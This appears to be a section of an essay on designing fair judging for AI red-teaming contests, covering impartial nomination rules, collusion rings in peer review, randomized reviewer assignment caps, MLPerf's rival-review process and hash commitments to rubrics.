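| First draw | Carl 2, Amir 1, Eli 1 | Dana 2, Bea 1, Fay 0 | Carl and Dana |
| Second draw | Carl 3, Dana 2, Fay 0 | Amir 2, Bea 1, Eli 1 | Carl and Amir |

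In the first draw, Dana competes only with Bea and Fay, and Amir, Carl and Eli make the nominations that decide between them. Dana's nominations affect only who wins in the other group, so they can't change Dana's chance of a prize. The same is true of every entrant and every split, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the nominations.

The second draw shows a drawback, because the two strongest entrants, Carl and Dana, are in the same group. Dana gets nothing with three nominations, while Amir wins a prize with two. Carl and Dana end up together in four of the ten possible splits. If there were only one prize, the organizer would also have to toss a coin between the two group leaders, and Carl would lose half the time in either of these draws.

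### What the theorems guarantee

No cleverer rule can avoid such costs completely. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, considered a contest in which each of n entrants nominates exactly one other and exactly one wins. If s_i is the number of nominations for entrant i, no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- Entrant i's own nomination never affects whether i wins.
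- If s_i = n − 1, meaning that everyone else nominated i, then i wins.
- If s_i = 0, then i doesn't win.

The full proof is difficult, but the problem is easy to see if entrants may abstain. Suppose everyone abstains. The rule still has to pick someone, say Eli. If Eli then nominates Fay, the first condition requires that Eli still win, even though Fay has the only nomination.

Holzman and Moulin also proved that an impartial rule can't treat all ballots alike unless it gives the prize to the same person whatever anyone writes. If Dana's ballot can't affect Dana's result and the organizer handles it like every other ballot, it can't affect anybody's result. The organizer of a two-group contest therefore has to know at least which group each ballot came from. Entrants in a small field may worry about being identified, because a rival who learns they gave a low grade could give them one next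 year.

Drawing lots makes it possible to guarantee something about the winner's support. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, let entrants nominate as many others as they like, or nobody. For a single prize, their rule puts each entrant at random into a group that only votes or a group that only competes. If the most popular entrant has Δ nominations, the winner has at least Δ/4 on average. The argument takes three steps:

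1. The favorite lands in the competing group half the time.
2. When that happens, on average half of the favorite's supporters are in the voting group, so Δ/2 of the nominations count.
3. The winner must have at least as many counted nominations as the favorite, which gives 1/2 × Δ/2 = Δ/4.

The worst case, a quarter, arises only when the whole contest has a single nomination. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, showed that the same rule guarantees 37.5% of Δ when the favorite has two nominations and about 44% when the favorite has ten. The loss also shrinks with more prizes, because the strongest entrants no longer compete for a single place.

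Fischer and Klimm found a better rule for one prize. The organizer puts the entrants in random order and makes the first one the provisional winner. Each later entrant takes over if they have at least as many nominations as the provisional winner, counting only those from people earlier in the order and leaving out any from the provisional winner. The people whose nominations count can no longer win, so nobody can improve their own chances through their nominations. On average, the winner has at least half as many nominations as the most-nominated entrant. But the organizer has to consider the ballots one by one, which makes it harder to keep them secret.

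No impartial rule can guarantee more than Δ/2 in every contest. Suppose Carl and Dana are the only entrants and nominate each other. One of them, say Dana, wins at most half the time. If Dana withdraws the nomination of Carl, Dana becomes the only entrant with a nomination. Because the rule is impartial, Dana's chance of winning can't change, so Dana still wins at most half the time.

This limit also comes from contests with very few nominations. Bousquet, Norin and Vetta proved in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) that an impartial rule can get as close to Δ as the organizer likes once the favorite has enough nominations. Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees only about three-quarters of Δ in that case. A contest with six entrants will never have many nominations, so its organizer should expect a real loss.

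An organizer can avoid the lottery by letting the number of prizes vary. Olckers and Walsh, in their survey, call this crucial for designing impartial rules. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, proposed a simple version called plurality with runners-up. Each entrant nominates one other, and whoever has the most nominations wins. If the winner leads by exactly one, a runner-up who nominated the winner also gets a prize. That runner-up couldn't have gained by naming a weaker entrant, because the runner-up and the winner would then have tied and both would have won. A contest with money for an occasional extra prize could use this rule.

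### Friends and employers

All these results depend on entrants caring only about winning and otherwise grading honestly, which is often not the case in AI contests. In the first draw above, suppose Carl and Bea work for the same lab. If Carl names Bea instead of Dana, Bea beats Dana by two to one and takes the second prize. The rule prevents Carl's vote from affecting his own prize, so he can help Bea without putting that prize at risk.

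Alon and colleagues proved that if a rule prevents any two entrants from both gaining by misreporting together, it can guarantee little more than a random draw. For a single prize among n entrants, where the favorite has support Δ, such a rule can guarantee a winner with expected support of at most Δ/(n − 1), while a random draw guarantees Δ/n. With 20 entrants, those guarantees are 1/19 and 1/20 of the favorite's support.

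Impartial selection also applies only to prizes for the entrants. Many red-teaming contests rank the attacked models as well, and an entrant who hopes to work for OpenAI could reject valid attacks on OpenAI's models without affecting their own chance of a prize. The organizer would still need a recusal rule to prevent this.

Computer science conferences face this problem because many of their reviewers also submit papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) examines rings whose members review each other's papers favorably, whatever their merit. The organizers of one AI conference found authors who had told each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hidden their conflicts of interest and asked to review one another's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. The public account is secondhand and doesn't identify the conference, so outsiders can't check it. But *Mitigating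 Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report of similar collusion in part of the Association for Computing Machinery. These cases establish that rings exist, but not how common they are.

Hiding entrants' names doesn't stop a ring, since its members can tell each other which entries are theirs. Splitting entrants into two groups, each grading the other, can even help a ring, because any two members in opposite groups grade each other. Three groups would prevent direct swaps if the first graded the second, the second the third, and the third the first, but three members, one in each group, could still form a circle in which each favors the next. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* proves that, in some realistic settings, organizers can always find an assignment without such short circles.

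Detecting a collusion ring afterward is harder. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* notes that no earlier research had shown that rings could be detected from the requests reviewers make for papers, although these requests seem a promising place to look.

### A cap on each pairing

Jecmen and colleagues proposed limiting the chance that any one reviewer is assigned a given paper. Conferences usually score how well each reviewer suits each paper, based on the reviewer's past work and requests, and software picks the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who understands the system can manipulate it to get a friend's paper. Their method instead calculates a probability for every pairing, keeps each one below a cap such as 50%, and uses them to draw the assignment at random.

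They tested this on data reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. The score estimated reviewers' expertise by how closely a paper's text resembled their earlier work. This is only a rough guide, and the researchers didn't measure whether the reviews would be worse.

The benefit was clearest in a simulation of one dishonest reviewer. Under the usual system, the reviewer eighth best suited to a paper never got it without asking, but could guarantee getting it by requesting it and rejecting all others. The cap reduced that chance to 50%. In another test, the researchers put reviewers into groups of 15 to represent colleagues, and kept members of each group from reviewing the same paper. This caused no further loss of expertise.

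To see how a cap affects a bargain, suppose two entrants agree to favor each other, and having a friend among the graders raises an entrant's chance of a prize from 20% to 50%. If the two draws are independent, the most the two entrants can expect is as follows.

| Cap on each pairing | Chance that both can keep the bargain | Average gain for each entrant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 percentage points |
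| 50% | 25% | 15 percentage points |
| 20% | 4% | 6 percentage points |

The cap makes the bargain less valuable and less reliable, since one entrant may do the favor and get nothing back. It works less well against larger rings. In a ring of four, each entrant has three friends, and with a 50% cap the chance that at least one of them grades that entrant's entry can be 87.5%.

Small contests cannot set a low cap on the probability that a given person grades a given entry. If each entry needs three graders and 24 people are eligible, that probability averages 3/24, so the cap cannot be below 12.5%. Jecmen and colleagues hit this limit when they tried a 10% cap on a conference of that size. With six entrants, each entry has only five possible graders, and the lowest possible cap is 60%. If the six are instead split into two equal groups that grade each other, two friends land in opposite groups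 60% of the time, and then each of them grades the other.

A cap also does not stop friends from giving biased grades when they are assigned each other's entries, a problem Jecmen and colleagues left for future work. An outside appeals panel might catch some of the biased grades.

### Rivals as reviewers in MLPerf

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, does almost the opposite of impartial selection. Companies that submit results review each other's submissions and can vote on objections to their own. In one 2025 round, 20 organizations submitted 201 results, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025). The submitters included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the server maker Dell, and Google Cloud.

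MLCommons, the organization that runs MLPerf, calls this a "balance of interests". It accepts that every reviewer has a stake and relies on competitors to keep each other honest. Under its rules as of May 2024, a typical round had four stages:

1. Companies upload encrypted submissions, so competitors can't see them before the deadline.
2. Soon after the deadline, all the submitters receive a summary of the results. They have a week to examine one another's work and file objections.
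3. A committee decides the objections by consensus if it can. If not, each company has one vote, and people from outside the submitting companies vote only to break a tie.
4. Companies make corrections and may withdraw any of their results. MLCommons publishes the rest about a week later.

Rivals should be good at catching a company that breaks the rules to look faster. AMD's engineers, for example, have the skill to find a forbidden shortcut in Nvidia's code and a commercial reason to report it. The committee can also waive small corrections, such as those that change performance by less than 2%, which discourages trivial objections.

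MLCommons uses audits as well as rivalry. Under its *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, an auditor can choose tests freely or at random and have the company help reproduce its results. Some errors still get through. According to its *MLPerf Training* page, MLCommons sometimes modifies or invalidates results after publication and keeps a public log of the changes.

Competitors may share an interest, which weakens this system. Dell Technologies and Nvidia have both submitted results from machines that use Nvidia's H100 chips. If a questionable technique made every H100 system look faster, Dell would have little reason to object. AMD has partners too, and in September 2026 it celebrated their "record-setting results" alongside its own on its *Posts tagged MLPerf* page.

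Such alliances could decide a vote. The rules give a company and its subsidiaries one vote between them, but suppliers and their customers vote separately. If 12 of 20 submitters sold systems with the same chip, they could win any simple-majority vote, but not a vote to depart from the rules, which would need 14. There is no public evidence that allies have protected each other this way, but the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, so outsiders couldn't easily find out.

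Submitters can also withdraw a result after seeing how their rivals did, so a company that came last can keep its result from being published. All the submitters may value this selective disclosure. They also have little reason to oppose a test that makes the whole industry's new hardware look good. MLCommons partly addresses this by asking advisory boards to approve new tests and by seeking opinions from people who don't submit results.

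Review by rivals would probably work less well in a red-teaming contest than in MLPerf. An MLPerf reviewer can point to a line of code or a log that proves a violation. A lab employee who says a dangerous recipe wouldn't work may be offering only an opinion, and the lab whose model wrote the recipe has a selfish reason to say the same. Review by rivals suits contests where reviewers can prove their objections and where no group of allies holds most of the votes.

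### Sealing the rules in advance

The organizer can have a stake too, and the safeguards above do little about that. In the contest with Ana and Ben, an organizer who saw the scores before setting the pass mark could choose the winner. One remedy is for the organizer to publish a commitment before anyone enters, which fixes the questions and rubric without revealing them.

The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The organizer publishes the hash before the contest opens and the file after it ends. Anyone can then run the program on the file and check that the result matches the published hash.

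A hash alone may not keep a short rubric secret. If the file contained only a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 10, an entrant could calculate all 11 possible hashes and see which one matched. To prevent this, the organizer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveal the string with the file at the end.

A matching hash proves that the file existed when the organizer published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. It leaves several other possibilities open:

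- **Someone may have seen the file early.** A hash of the FrontierMath problems wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had access to most of them.
- **The questions may be unfair.** An organizer can commit to a test that suits one lab's models.
- **The judges may have ignored the rubric.** Checking this requires the submissions and the verdicts.
- **There may be other hashes.** An organizer could publish hashes of ten rubrics in different places and reveal only the one that gave the preferred result. A single official page for each contest's commitment would make this harder.

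Organizers who want to reuse a test can't publish all of it afterward. They could hash each question separately and let an auditor check a random sample against the hashes. If an organizer had altered 30 of 300 questions, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered question about 96% of the time.

Commitments can also protect the draw in a two-group contest. Dana wins a prize in the first draw above but not in the second, so an organizer who had seen the nominations could keep drawing until a friend won. To prevent this, the organizer could publish a numbered list of entrants and a formula for assigning them to groups based on the results of a state lottery to be held after the grading deadline. Nobody could predict the groups while grading, and anyone could check them afterward.
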